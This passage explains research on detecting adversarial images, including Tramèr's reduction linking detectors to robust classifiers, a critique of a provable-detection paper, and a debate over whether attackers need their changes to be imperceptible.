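Tramèr's reduction turns a detector that is robust at distance ε into a classifier that is robust at ε/2. When the detector rejects an image, the classifier searches nearby for one that the detector accepts. Error-correcting codes have a similar gap between detection and correction. If a sender transmits either 000 or 111, two flipped bits can't turn one message into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors but can correct only one.

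The reduction also works in reverse, turning a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector searches within ε/2 of each incoming picture and rejects it if any picture there gets a different label. If it accepted a wrongly labelled picture within ε of the original, every picture within ε/2 of the accepted one would have the same wrong label, including one halfway to the original. But that halfway picture is within ε/2 of the original, where the classifier is right, so this can't happen. The drawback is that the detector also rejects benign pictures close to a boundary between labels.

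Both searches can take impractically long, but they need no extra training data. Tramèr knows of no way to gain robustness from slow computation alone, so he argues that a surprising claim about a detector deserves as much doubt as the equivalent claim about a classifier. A 2021 paper reported a detector with 95% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, a false-alarm rate of at most 20% and a missed-detection rate of at most 19% at an L2 budget of 4. Even if none of these errors overlap, the detector handles at least 100 − 5 − 20 − 19 = 56% of images correctly. That implies a classifier with 56% accuracy at a budget of 2, while the best known classifier had 10% accuracy at that budget.

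Most of the detectors Tramèr checked had been tested only against fixed attacks that were not designed to evade them. Methods with mathematical proofs gave much more consistent results. One certified detector had 37% accuracy at 8/255, and a certified classifier had 39% at 4/255, almost exactly as the reduction predicts.

The reduction needs a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, so that two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. Lp norms do, and so does the version of LPIPS that Laidlaw and colleagues use. Human judgement doesn't provide such a distance, because two changes may each be too small to notice while their sum is obvious. The reduction therefore doesn't apply directly to a detector claimed to catch every imperceptible change.

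### A recent claim of provable detection

*Provable Adversarial Detection*, by a team at Fujitsu Research, claims the first guarantees of when detection must succeed. The method multiplies each pixel value by a power of ten, drops the fraction, and rounds to the prime number just below or just above, depending on a secret bit. When multiplying by 100, for example, 0.38 becomes 38, which is rounded to 37 or 41 and scaled back to 0.37 or 0.41. The detector then compares the picture's nearest neighbours among these rounded pictures with its nearest neighbours in a classifier's inner layer, because an attack should disturb the two sets differently.

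The key theorem guarantees a minimum mismatch for an altered picture, but that minimum can be zero. It is proportional to (γ − D)² if γ exceeds D, and zero otherwise, where γ is a gap between the nearer and farther neighbours in the inner layer and D is the largest distance between any two neighbours among the rounded pictures. The paper gives an example with γ = 3.567. If the example uses CIFAR-10, the paper's default, and distances are the plain L2 distances in its definitions, the minimum is zero whenever two of the neighbours differ by a root mean square of more than about 0.064 per value, as different photographs usually do. The guarantees also depend on assumptions about how the network responds to small changes, and the paper describes them as local.

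In experiments, the detector was more than 95% accurate against 12 of 13 kinds of attack, and 84–90% accurate against attackers who knew the design but not the secret bits. The paper doesn't cite Tramèr, but his check can be applied roughly by assuming that half the test pictures were benign, the budget was 8/255 and the classifier had a 5% error rate. The 97.9% accuracy against one standard set of attacks then implies a classifier with about 91% accuracy at 4/255, well above the 79% that Tramèr measured in 2022. The results against informed attackers imply only 63–75% accuracy, which is not surprising.

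The secret bits complicate this check because Tramèr's reduction requires that no picture within ε defeat the detector, whereas a secret may only stop the attacker from finding one that does. The classifier's search could still find such a picture by accident. A detector with a secret could therefore work well without implying that a robust classifier exists, but its protection would end if the secret leaked.

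### Do attackers need to be indistinguishable?

All this work on small perturbations matters for security only if attackers have a reason to keep their changes small. Gilmer and colleagues examined the scenarios that defence papers used as motivation, and in each one they found an easier attack:

- *Stop signs.* An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it.
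- *Number plates.* People may review the photographs from traffic cameras, so a driver would do better with a spray that makes the plate unreadable to people as well.
- *Cheques.* A bank will reverse a payment sooner if the amount doesn't match the picture of the cheque, which makes ordinary forgery more attractive.
- *Face recognition.* A good prosthetic disguise fools both the camera and the guard.

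This argument assumes that attackers can choose their method. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny or work for longer. But if an attacker can still succeed with a cruder change or a different starting picture, indistinguishability is helpful, though not required.

Franzmeyer and colleagues reply, in effect, that an attacker whose attack has to last must stay hidden, because detection can lead the victim to take countermeasures, as intrusion alarms do in ordinary computer security. They cite Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, as evidence that capable attackers prioritize avoiding detection. Their argument requires that the attack take time, that someone be monitoring the system, and that an alarm lead to an effective response. It doesn't apply to a thief who needs to unlock a stolen phone only once, or to an attack on a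 robot that has no safe mode to enter after an alarm.

The two positions are largely compatible because they concern different observers. Gilmer and colleagues looked for an attacker who must fool a person comparing the altered input with the original. Franzmeyer and colleagues consider a detector that has no original and compares the inputs with normal behaviour. The need for lasting stealth is therefore a reason to limit accumulated evidence, not to require a small norm. Franzmeyer and colleagues' simulations fit this, since the detector caught most norm-bounded attacks but not the perfect illusory ones, which had a far larger budget.

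Neither side has much evidence from real attacks on machine-learning models. Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches, and one convincing counterexample would overturn their negative finding. Text with hidden characters comes close to being one, since the reader sees the original message, but a spammer only needs the message to be readable. Stuxnet shows that stealth mattered to one well-funded attacker, but it targeted an industrial control system, not a machine-learning model.
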